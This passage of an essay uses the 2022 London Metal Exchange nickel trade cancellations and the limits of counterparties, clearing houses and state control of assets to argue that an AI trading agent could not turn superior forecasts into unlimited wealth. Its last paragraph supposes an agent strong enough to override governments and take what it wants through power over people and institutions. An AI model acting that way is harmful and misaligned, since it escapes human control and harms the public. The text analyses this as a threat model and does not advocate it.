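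Traders keep their profits only as long as other people honor them. In March 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled within hours, to over $100,000 a ton. The exchange suspended trading and canceled about $12 billion of that day's trades because it feared that some of its members could not pay what they owed. Sellers lost their profits even though nobody had accused them of wrongdoing. The hedge fund Elliott sued for about $456 million and Jane Street for about $15 million, but in 2023 an English court ruled that the exchange had acted lawfully.

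An agent that won by any of the four routes would face the same problem. If it held contracts entitling it to $1 trillion from traders who owned $100 billion in total, it could collect at most $100 billion from them. Many exchanges use a clearing house, a company that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees payment. But clearing houses have limited funds too, and many have rules that let them reduce payments to winners in a crisis. More intelligence would help the agent choose counterparties who could pay, but it would not increase their wealth.

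An agent that collected everything it was owed would still hold its wealth as bank deposits, shares and property titles, which depend on banks, company registers and courts. A government could tax these assets heavily or freeze them. An agent powerful enough to prevent this could take what it wanted without trading, but its wealth would then come from its power over people and institutions much more than from accurate forecasts.
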